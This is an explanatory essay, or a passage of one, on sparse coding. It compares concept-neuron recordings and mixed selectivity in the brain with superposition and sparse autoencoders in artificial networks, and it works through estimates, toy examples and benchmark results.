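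In all, 132 of the 993 recorded units responded to at least one picture. (Some units combined the impulses of several neurons.) Of the 132, 51 responded consistently to different views of a particular person, animal, building or object, and eight of those responded to two such things. The researchers did not conclude that each neuron represents a single concept, because they had tested only a tiny share of the things each patient knew. If a neuron responded to just one of those things, they would have been very lucky to find that thing in half an hour.

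### From a hundred pictures to everything a person knows

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned that last argument into an estimate. They wanted to know *a*, the share of all the things a person recognises that would make a neuron respond. An experiment shows only S of those things, and the neuron responds to r of them. If every value of *a* is equally likely beforehand, the probability of each value after the experiment is proportional to

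aʳ(1 − a)ˢ⁻ʳ

This corrects for the concepts the experimenters never showed. If a neuron responds to 1 picture out of 100, the most likely value of *a* is 1 percent. For someone who recognises 20,000 things, that is 200 of them. If a neuron responds to none of the 100 pictures, the most likely value is zero, but the 95 percent range extends to 2.9 percent, or 580 things, so the lack of response is weak evidence that the neuron responds to nothing.

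However, treating each neuron separately would make the code look too dense. A neuron that responds to none of 100 pictures gives an average estimate of about 1 percent, and averaging over a thousand such neurons still gives 1 percent. But two silent neurons amount to 200 failures to respond, which should halve the estimate. Waydo and colleagues therefore calculated one distribution for each recording session, using the number of neurons that responded to any picture and the number of pictures that activated any neuron. This method assumes that neurons respond independently and share the same *a*.

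The researchers applied the method to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. Counting a response only if it exceeded the baseline by five standard deviations gave an average *a* of 0.54 percent, while a threshold of three standard deviations gave 1.2 percent. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 percent.

By the averaging rule, *a* is also the average share of neurons that respond to a concept. The medial temporal lobes have about a billion neurons, so at 0.54 percent a typical concept activates about 5 million of them. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

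Waydo and colleagues regard these figures as upper limits. An electrode may have more than 100 neurons within range but pick up only one to five, and the patients saw mostly familiar people and places, which may evoke more responses than unfamiliar ones. The figures could also be too low, because some of the unresponsive units may have nothing to do with recognising things. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate from 0.54 to 0.9 percent.

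### Two kinds of neuron

One of their checks suggests that a minority of neurons produced most of the responses. If *a* were 0.54 percent for every neuron, a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures would contain 15.9 responsive units and 17.9 effective pictures. The actual averages were 7.9 and 16.4, so the number of pictures was close to the prediction, but only about half as many units responded as predicted.

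Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this with later recordings in which patients saw an average of 97 pictures. They compared a model in which every neuron has the same value of *a* to a model with two groups of neurons. The table shows the data for 1,194 units in the hippocampus and approximate predictions calculated from the fitted values.

| Pictures that drove the unit | Units recorded | Predicted with one group | Predicted with two groups |
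|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | fewer than 1 | 18 |

A one-group model cannot explain why so many units never responded while others responded to three or more pictures. A two-group model fits better, with about 6 percent of units responding to 2.6 percent of pictures and the other 94 percent responding to 0.1 percent. Allowing for units that combined two neurons made the contrast stronger.

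This changes the estimate of concepts per neuron much more than that of neurons per concept. Both models imply that an average picture activates about a quarter of a percent of the units, because both must match the total number of responses. But if a person recognises 20,000 things, a neuron in the small group responds to about 520 of them and one in the large group to about 20. The small group produces around 60 percent of all responses, so the neurons that experimenters notice are unusual.

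These figures can appear to conflict with other studies because they use different measures. Waydo and colleagues compare their result with a value of about 33 percent from a visual area of the monkey's temporal lobe, but that value is a Treves–Rolls ratio, which depends on weak responses as well as strong ones. Magyar and Collins point out that a high ratio can therefore coexist with very rare strong responses. For example, if a neuron's response to ordinary stimuli averages 1 impulse per second, with a standard deviation of 1.4, its ratio is 0.34. If the neuron also fires at 10 impulses per second for one stimulus in a thousand, the ratio falls only to 0.33.

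### How many concepts are active?

Even a perfect measurement of how often a neuron responds would leave open how many concepts are active at once. Suppose a person knows C concepts, A of them are active at a time, and a given neuron helps to represent m of them. If A and m are small compared with C, then approximately

share of stimuli that activate the neuron = A × m / C

Magyar and Collins suggest that C could be a million if it includes individual memories. They estimate a share of 0.06 percent for the larger group after allowing for combined units, which makes A × m equal to 600. The recordings are therefore consistent with one concept being active at a time and each neuron taking part in 600, or with 20 being active and each neuron taking part in 30.

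Several concepts could well be active at once, because a picture of one person can bring related people and events to mind. The Jennifer Aniston neuron later responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared in the same television series. These recordings are the closest biological evidence for the idea that only a few concepts are active at a time, but they constrain the product of A and m, not A itself.

Recent work confirms that highly selective neurons exist. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) describes 314 units that each responded to only one picture, 86 of which also responded to the written name. The same paper notes that any of the unresponsive units might have responded selectively to a concept that wasn't shown, a problem Waydo and colleagues tried to correct for. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey,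 Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that context does not change the responses of neurons in this region. This is easier to explain if the neurons represent a person or thing than if they represent a particular event involving that person or thing.

It is less clear what it means for a neuron to respond to several people. Cao and colleagues (2025) found neurons that respond to groups of faces with similar features, regardless of identity or familiarity. The features that drove these neurons also predicted their responses to new faces. Such a neuron might respond to 50 people because they look alike, so counting it as part of 50 separate concepts would be misleading.

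The activity of whole populations also reflects how concepts are related. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units while patients viewed ten pictures from each of ten categories. A program trained on the activity patterns could identify the category of pictures left out of its training. This would be impossible if every concept activated an unrelated set of neurons.

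*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* describes the code for categories as distributed. In data from 721 hippocampal neurons, a decoding model used many of the neurons in each group, although each contributed only in a few short time intervals. This does not conflict with the low shares of responsive neurons that Waydo and colleagues found, because a neuron can be useful to a decoder without responding strongly.

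### Why combinations are useful in the prefrontal cortex

A memory system has to keep different items apart, whereas a system that follows rules often has to combine them. Suppose an animal gets a reward for a blue square or a green diamond, but not for a blue diamond or a green square. Neither colour nor shape alone predicts the reward. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or (XOR).

Neuron A fires for anything blue and neuron B for anything square. A linear readout is a cell that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. With weights u and v for A and B, it has to meet four conditions:

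- *Blue square, reward:* u + v is above t.
- *Green diamond, reward:* 0 is above t.
- *Blue diamond, no reward:* u is no higher than t.
- *Green square, no reward:* v is no higher than t.

Adding the first two conditions shows that u + v must be above 2t, but adding the last two shows that it cannot be, so no choice of weights works. The problem disappears if there is a neuron C that fires only for blue squares.

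| Stimulus | A | B | C | 2C − A − B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Blue diamond | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
| Green square | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| Green diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

A threshold of −0.5 now separates the rewarded stimuli from the others. Neuron C has nonlinear mixed selectivity, which means its response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts. A neuron that only added A and B would not help, because the readout can already add them.

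There are 16 ways to divide four stimuli into rewarded and unrewarded ones. A linear readout of A and B can learn 14 of them. Adding C makes all 16 learnable because the four activity patterns then span three dimensions instead of lying in a plane, which gives the readout more ways to separate them. With three yes-or-no variables, a linear readout of neurons that each respond to one variable can learn only 104 of the 256 possible rules, but adding enough mixed neurons makes all 256 learnable.

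In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues found neurons with mixed selectivity in monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. The population's activity had close to the largest possible number of dimensions, and this number fell when the monkeys made mistakes. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022), Dang, Li and colleagues found mixed selectivity in more neurons in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex during a working-memory task.

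### How dense should a mixed code be?

A population of neurons can combine variables without dense activity. Four neurons that each respond to one of the four stimuli also support all 16 rules, with only one neuron active at a time. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports such cells in mice making navigation decisions, and a relatively small number of them accurately represented an XOR rule.

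Denser codes have an advantage when neurons are noisy or few. Among 1,000 neurons, two unrelated patterns differ in about 500 if half the neurons are active in each pattern, but in only about 95 if 5 percent are active. The dense patterns are therefore easier to tell apart when every neuron is equally noisy, although much of this advantage disappears if silent neurons are less noisy than active ones. *Synaptic Plasticity and Connectivity Requirements to Produce Stimulus-Pair Specific Responses* describes a model in which sparser networks had more selective neurons but made unreliable decisions, because the cells that read the code received too little input to overcome random background activity.

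Similar stimuli complicate the choice. Mixed selectivity arises easily when a small set of inputs feeds a much larger population of neurons through random connections, which is called expansion. The table is based on a simple model of expansion in which inputs are normally distributed and each neuron in the larger population fires when its total input exceeds a threshold. It shows how many of the neurons active for one stimulus stay active for another. A noisy copy of the stimulus has a correlation of 0.9 with the original, and a different combination that shares one of its two parts has a correlation of 0.5.

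| Share of neurons active | Still active for a noisy copy | Still active for the related combination | Expected for an unrelated stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 67% | 50% |
| 5% | 64% | 24% | 5% |

The sparser code is better at discrimination because related combinations share fewer active neurons. But it also reduces the overlap between the responses to a stimulus and to a noisy copy of it, so a readout trained on one version is less likely to classify another correctly. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi analysed this trade-off in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (2013). In the realistic cases they considered, the best compromise was for a neuron to respond to about 10 percent of inputs, which is much denser than the estimates for the hippocampus.

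### Learning changes the code

The best code may also depend on how well the animal knows the task. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in two macaques while the animals learned the colour-and-shape rule described above. They began recording in the first session, whereas many earlier experiments studied animals that were already trained.

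At first, the neurons responded to random mixtures of colour, shape and the XOR combination, and a linear decoder could read out all three. As the monkeys learned, colour and shape became harder to decode, and so did the width of the shape, which was never relevant to the task. The XOR combination, which predicted the reward, did not become harder to decode. The population's activity became lower-dimensional as its neurons specialised in the rule.

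Wójcik and colleagues then introduced pink and khaki, which followed the same rule as blue and green. Early on, a neuron's preference between the first two colours did not predict its preference between the new ones (correlation −0.15). By the end, the two preferences were correlated at 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked well on the other. The monkeys' neural code now generalised across the colour pairs, although the neurons had lost some of their ability to discriminate between stimuli.

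This decline in dimensions does not make the responses sparser, because a neuron that responds only to the rewarded combinations fires for two of the four stimuli, whereas neuron C fires for one. The change does save energy in one sense, since the researchers showed mathematically that a population specialised in the XOR combination can perform the task with the least total firing. They also caution that animals that must switch between several conflicting rules may keep more dimensions, which could explain why Rigotti and colleagues found so many in trained monkeys.

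### Comparing areas

The percentages from different areas cannot be ranked against each other because the studies defined a response differently. In V1, about 0.5 percent of neurons responded to an image at more than half their own peak. The auditory figure of 5 percent uses a threshold of an increase of 20 impulses per second, and the hippocampal figures use a threshold of five standard deviations above baseline. The species, stimuli and recording methods also differ.

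Sparseness varies even between neighbouring areas that exchange signals. The four memory areas that Magyar and Collins analysed can be compared more fairly because the experimenters used the same pictures and threshold for all of them. An average picture activated 0.22 to 0.26 percent of units in the hippocampus, entorhinal cortex and amygdala, but 0.68 percent in the parahippocampal cortex. The two-group model also fitted the parahippocampal data poorly.

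Only a small minority of neurons responded strongly in the visual, auditory and memory recordings, but for different reasons. Auditory neurons can be broadly tuned and still rarely respond strongly, while many neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to very few of the things a person knows. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, contrast these medial temporal neurons with the more distributed codes that support general knowledge in the neocortex. In the prefrontal cortex, a neuron's selectivity can change over a few weeks of training, so a single sparseness score would depend on the stage of learning as much as on the brain area.

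## From active neurons to active features: what sparse autoencoders assume

Researchers can read every unit of an artificial network for any input, so they can calculate exactly how sparse the unit activity is. But this doesn't show how many features are active, because superposition spreads each feature over many units and mixes many features in each unit. Sparse autoencoders are designed to undo this mixing, on the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

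### Sparseness indices on network units

In *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017) applied neuroscientists' measures of sparseness to the units of three image models. AlexNet and VggNet had learned to classify photographs, while SHMAX was a stack of sparse coding layers. They showed each model 2,000 synthetic textures and calculated the lifetime sparseness of its units. All the units were sparse to some degree, and each model's top layer was the sparsest. Kurtosis, the share of silent units and population sparseness gave similar results.

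AlexNet and VggNet developed sparse activity without being trained for it. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this partly to the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. When they trained a version of AlexNet with a sigmoid function instead, which maps any input to a value between 0 and 1, sparseness was much lower.

This effect can be large even when the input is pure noise. If a unit's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit scores 0.68 on the Vinje–Gallant index after a ReLU and about 0.15 after a sigmoid. The input is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the activation function.

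The index also fails when units can take negative values, as they can in most of the activation vectors that SAEs reconstruct. If a unit's values average zero, the Treves–Rolls ratio is zero and the index takes its maximum value of 1, even if the unit is active on every input.

### Three features in two units

A better index would not solve the main problem. Suppose a network stores three features in two units by pointing them in directions 120 degrees apart:

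- **d**₁ = (1, 0)
- **d**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- **d**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads a feature by computing a weighted sum, as the encoder did in the first section's toy case, and then applying a ReLU. The table shows the results when each active feature has a strength of 1.

| Active features | Activation | Units active | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
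| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The input with the most active features has no active units. Rotating the three directions by 10 degrees would make both units active for every feature, without changing the features themselves.

The mismatch grows with the size of the network. Suppose 768 units store 16,384 independent, equally common features in random directions, and about 34 of them are active at a time. Each feature is active on 0.2 percent of inputs, which gives it a kurtosis of about 480. But each unit adds up positive and negative contributions from all the active features, so its values form a nearly perfect bell curve, with a kurtosis of about 0.09. Measuring only the units would therefore suggest a dense code. A network with thousands of active features would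 produce much the same bell curves, so dense unit activity can't show whether the features are sparse.

### When superposition pays

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data to find out when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They found that this depended on how sparse the features were. The paper reports that when features are sparse, superposition lets a network compress more than a linear model could, but it causes interference that a nonlinear step has to filter out.

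The three-feature example shows why. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. Giving two features a unit each and always guessing the average for the third produces an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Storing all three 120 degrees apart, according to the table, causes no error when one feature is active, an error of 0.5 when two are active and 3 when all three are. The expected error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

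| Each feature is active on | Error if the network drops one feature | Error with superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of inputs | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| 33% of inputs | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% of inputs | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Superposition is better when p is below one-third and worse when p is above it. Without the ReLU it would never be better, because no linear method can rebuild three such features from two numbers with an error below p(1 − p).

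The errors occur when features are active together, so rarity matters only because it makes this unlikely. If exactly one of the three features were active on every input, each would be active a third of the time and superposition would cause no error. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which can share dimensions because they almost never appear together.

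*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes superposition itself as likely to carry over to real networks, but the geometry of the toy features as much less certain to. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a different geometry in networks trained to compress lists of the words that occur together in internet text, where features are correlated. The networks arranged features according to which ones tend to be active together, so interference between them could help instead of adding noise. For example, if two features that often occur together have an overlap of 0.5, each raises the other's reading from 1 to 1.5 when both are active. When only one is active, the other gets a false reading of 0.5, which the network can remove by subtracting 0.5 before the ReLU. Such features overlap too much to be nearly orthogonal, so they don't meet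 the second condition of the linear representation hypothesis.

There is also some direct evidence that features add up in real networks. Klindt and colleagues gave a vision model one image of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together. The sum of the activations for the first two images resembled the activation for the third. Across ten such examples, the resemblance was well above a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the images' pixels gave no such result (p ≈ 0.88). This supports the idea that an activation is a sum of features, but each image contained only one or two objects, so the test doesn't show how many features are usually in the sum.

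### How many active features can be recovered

Superposition is reversible only up to a point. Klindt and colleagues base the case for sparse coding on compressed sensing, the theory of how to recover a long, sparse list of numbers from a smaller number of measurements. If k of n features are active in a d-dimensional activation, recovery requires roughly

k ln(n/k) ≲ d

The left side comes from counting the ways to choose k features from n. The natural logarithm of that number is about k ln(n/k) + k. Each combination has to produce a distinguishable activation, and noise limits how much information each dimension can carry.

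For a dictionary of 49,152 features and an activation of 768 dimensions, the condition gives:

| Active features (k) | Share of the dictionary | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13% | about 425 |
| 129 | 0.26% | about 767 |
| 500 | 1.0% | about 2,300 |

A code with 500 active features uses only 1 percent of the dictionary, but 768 dimensions are far too few to recover it. The number of dimensions needed depends much more on the number of active features than on the size of the dictionary. With 64 active features, doubling the dictionary adds 44 dimensions, while doubling the number of active features adds 337.

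These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The constant in front of the formula depends on the noise and the method of recovery, and a constant of 2 would raise the requirement for 64 active features to 850 dimensions, more than the 768 available. Fewer dimensions are needed if features occur only in certain combinations, because there are fewer possibilities to distinguish. Features with similar directions are harder to separate.

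*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a theorem by Donoho and Elad that guarantees a unique answer under a stricter condition. The condition is that k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the largest overlap between any two dictionary vectors. In the three-feature example μ is 0.5, so the limit is 1.5 and the guarantee holds only when a single feature is active. Two active features can be ambiguous, since features 1 and 2 at strength 1 give the same activation as feature 3 at strength −1.

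SAEs rule out that particular confusion because their codes have no negative entries, but others remain. For example, strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) give the same activation, since adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change it. A method that looks for the sparsest code will choose (1, 1, 0). If the network had all three features active, that choice would be wrong, and the mistake would not show up in the reconstruction.

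The condition also assumes that the dictionary is known and that the method can search for the best code. An SAE has to learn its dictionary and computes each code in one encoder pass, so it can fail even on data that easily meet the condition.

### What each kind of SAE holds fixed

SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep codes sparse. The four most common designs limit different quantities. For example, suppose an encoder with four latents computes scores of 9, 7, 6 and 1 for an image patch showing a crowded street, and 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 for one showing clear sky.

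| Design | Code for the street | Code for the sky | What training limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, subtracting 2.5 | 6.5, 4.5, 3.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | Total activity, averaged over inputs |
| TopK, k = 2 | 9, 7, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | L0 on every input |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 9, 7, 6, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | Mean L0 over a batch |
| JumpReLU, threshold 2.5 | 9, 7, 6, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | Mean L0, through a penalty |

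The original design uses an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the code's entries, which limits total activity but doesn't set the number of active latents. It also makes strong latents weaker than they should be. If a feature has strength 1, the value f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf is 1 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.2 reduces the latent to 0.9.

A TopK encoder keeps the k highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. Population sparseness, measured by L0, is therefore the same for an image of a crowded street as for one of a clear sky. TopK doesn't constrain latent densities, so one latent could be active on every input and another on none.

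A **BatchTopK** encoder keeps the b × k highest scores across a batch of b inputs. L0 can then differ between inputs, although its average in each batch is k. After training, users replace the comparison within a batch with a single threshold for all latents, so the code for one input no longer depends on the others.

**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and lower ones become zero. The penalty counts active latents instead of summing their values, and its weight λ indirectly determines the mean L0.

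None of these designs sets the density of any individual latent. Many researchers add a term that revives latents that never activate, but it affects only the latents with the lowest densities.

A reported L0 therefore depends partly on how the SAE is configured. A TopK SAE with k = 32 has an L0 of 32 whatever network it is trained on. L0 can be the same even when the latents are meaningless. One of the controls in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has random weights and a threshold tuned to match the trained SAE's L0 of about 25. The reconstruction error at a given L0 is more informative about the data than L0 itself, but it only measures how well a few latents can approximate the activations.

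### The geometry built into each encoder

An SAE's design also determines which features it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea of a receptive field from neuroscience. A latent's receptive field is the region of activation space where it is active. For a latent to represent exactly one concept, its receptive field must contain the activations with that concept and no others.

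In L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the units exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. These designs assume that such a boundary can separate each concept from the others. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active when its score is among the highest. Whether it ranks that high depends mainly on the direction of the activation, and much less on its length, so this design assumes that concepts differ in angle.

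Suppose three concepts point in directions 20 degrees apart, and their activations vary in length. A latent aligned with the middle concept scores 1 for an activation of length 1 in its own direction, but 1.88 for an activation of length 2 in a neighbouring direction. No threshold on this score can accept the first and reject the second. A TopK encoder with k = 1 classifies both correctly because it keeps only the highest-scoring latent, which in the second case is the neighbour's own, with a score of 2.

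TopK has a different weakness because it uses the same number of latents, k, for every input. Some concepts may need only one latent, while others need two or more. If k is 1, concepts that need more lose part of their description, and if k is 2, concepts that need only one get an unrelated extra latent. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs can vary the number of latents from input to input.

Hindupur and colleagues report that SAEs failed to recover concepts that didn't fit the SAEs' assumptions, both in toy data and in real activations. They also designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both kinds of concept, and it found some that the other designs missed. If a TopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE find different features in the same layer, each could be missing features that the other can detect, so the difference doesn't prove that the layer is ambiguous.

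### What happens when L0 is wrong

Many researchers choose L0 by weighing sparseness against reconstruction error, as if any low value were acceptable. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this assumption with toy networks whose true features they knew. The first network had five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 40 percent of the time, so the true L0 was 2. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features.

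The researchers then started another SAE from the correct dictionary and set its L0 to 1.8, but training moved it away from that dictionary. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four gained a positive component of it, and when it tended to occur without them, the component was negative. The five features were at right angles to one another, so interference cannot explain the mixing.

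This happens because a mixed latent can partly make up for a missing one. Suppose two features at right angles are both active at strength 1, but the SAE can use only one latent. With a correct dictionary, it reconstructs one feature and misses the other, for a squared error of 1. Tilting each latent 10 degrees towards the other feature reduces the error to 0.66. When only one feature is active, the tilt raises the error from 0 to 0.03. The tilt can therefore lower the average error even if the features occur together much less often than apart.

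A larger toy network had 50 correlated features and a true L0 of 11. The SAE learned the features exactly when its L0 matched this value. At an L0 of 18, it learned many of them but mixed others, and at an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent. The mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would select the wrong one.

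Training also corrects an L0 that starts too high more easily than one that starts too low. When L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training, the SAE still found the right features, but when it started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

In a real network nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing. Mixed latents share components, which increases the average overlap between dictionary vectors. In the toy network, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that used only a few latents to detect labelled properties of the text also worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may be mixtures.

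The figure of 200 is closer to a measurement than an L0 chosen in advance, but it is still uncertain. For one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the overlap stayed low over a wide range of L0, and the paper recommends the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, which suggests that no single setting suits every latent. JumpReLU SAEs may do better because they adjust a threshold for each latent. In the toy network, their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, so it depended partly on the data.

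We cannot use the recovery condition to judge whether 200 active features is plausible without knowing how many features the model has in total. Recovering 200 active features would take about 1,020 dimensions if the model had 32,768 features, and about 3,100 if it had a billion. Gemma-2-2b's activations have 2,304 dimensions, which is enough in the first case but not in the second.

### Tests with known features

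An SAE can fail even with the correct settings. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents and a target L0 of 20. The features were independent, so correlations could not cause mixing.

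When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. For the BatchTopK SAE, only three of the 3,200 features had an overlap above 0.8 with any latent. By the formula, 20 active features need just over 100 dimensions, so this test is right at the limit of recovery. TopK's success shows that the task was possible and that the other SAEs failed because of how they learned.

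In a second test, some features were active on 6 percent of inputs and others on fewer than one in 100,000. Each of the four designs explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. The SAEs would score higher if each feature were weighted by how often it occurs, because the most common 7 percent of features in this test produce half of all the activity and the most common 43 percent produce almost 99 percent. An SAE could therefore describe a typical input reasonably well and still miss most of the network's features, including rare ones that a researcher may care about most.

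*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. Its features are correlated, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. By the formula, recovery needs about 210 dimensions, far fewer than the 768 available. The paper also reports results from simple classifiers trained on the correct answers, one for each of the 4,096 most common features. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected, was 0.974 out of 1, so the information is present and easy to read.

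The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activations from small groups of their latents as well as from all of them, and they reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Raising L0 led the SAEs to detect more feature occurrences but also to make more false detections. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the lowest reconstruction error but were poor at finding the true features. Squeezing the same features into fewer dimensions improved their reconstructions but made their latents worse, which suggests that they were using chance overlaps between features.

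Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs struggle even when the linear representation hypothesis is true, so their failures on language models do not prove the hypothesis false. The comparison with the classifiers is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, which had no labels and only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Too few latents cause mixing much as too low an L0 does. The researchers limited the number of latents because they expect real networks to have more features than any SAE has latents.

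### Random dictionaries and random networks

Since the true features of a real network aren't available for comparison, researchers can check whether an SAE does better than a version that has learned little or nothing. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. In their strongest baseline, each dictionary vector kept an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This baseline scored 0.87 for how well short descriptions predict when latents are active, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. It scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting labelled concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for changing one fact in the model without disturbing others.

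This baseline is only partly random. A vector with an overlap of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have an overlap of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to it. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so a vector could move a long way towards a true feature without breaking the rule. Freezing the dictionary completely lowered the share of variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58 for one design, and scores for editing facts from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62 for another. Concept detection hardly changed. With 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

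Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on normal Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. They mostly used k = 32, so L0 was the same by design. A language model then described what activates each latent, and the researchers tested how well the description predicted the latent's activity. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. They fell close to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

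A random network can produce sparse, describable latents because text is already sparse. Each word is rare, and a random network responds to the same word in much the same way each time. If an activation is **x** = **Dz**, where **z** is a sparse code and **D** a dictionary, multiplying it by any matrix **W** gives **Wx** = (**WD**)**z**, which changes the dictionary but leaves the code exactly as sparse. Heap and colleagues also passed three sparse features in two dimensions through a small random network with ReLUs, and the three arms of the data were still visible in the output. In some of their tests, random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser.

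The random networks' activations may well contain only a few active features at a time, as SAEs assume. But those features come from the text, so finding a sparse code in a trained network does not show that training produced it. The effect may be weaker in other domains. In an earlier experiment with chess-playing models, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that words are.

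They did find one measure that separated trained language models from random ones, which was how many different tokens activate a latent. In random networks, most latents responded to one token or a few at every depth, whereas latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represent something more abstract than individual words.

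## Active features in text, image and sound

If data can make an SAE's code sparse even when the network is random, the number of active features may depend on the kind of data the network processes. Words are discrete and most are rare, while images and sounds vary continuously. Published SAEs for image models often activate far more latents per input than SAEs for language models, but much of that gap comes from how researchers trained the SAEs.

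### Speech and photographs under one sparse coding model

Types of data are easier to compare without a network in between. Dodds and DeWeese (2019), in *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, fitted the same sparse coding model to recorded speech and to photographs of natural scenes. They converted the speech into spectrograms, which show the intensity of each frequency over time, and cut these into 216-millisecond segments. Each segment had 6,400 values (256 frequencies at 25 time points), so they cut the photographs into patches of 80×80 pixels to match. They then reduced both datasets to their first 200 principal components and rescaled each component to the same variance, a step called whitening. They trained dictionaries of 200 and 2,000 patterns on the results, adjusting the sparseness penalty until the error was about 3 percent of the signal's power.

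Their sparseness score for a list of responses y is

S = 0.80 − (mean of |y|) / √(mean of y²)

This sparseness score is 0.80 minus the square root of the Treves–Rolls ratio, calculated from absolute values. It is 0 for values that follow a bell curve centred on zero, and close to 0.80 for a long list with a single active entry.

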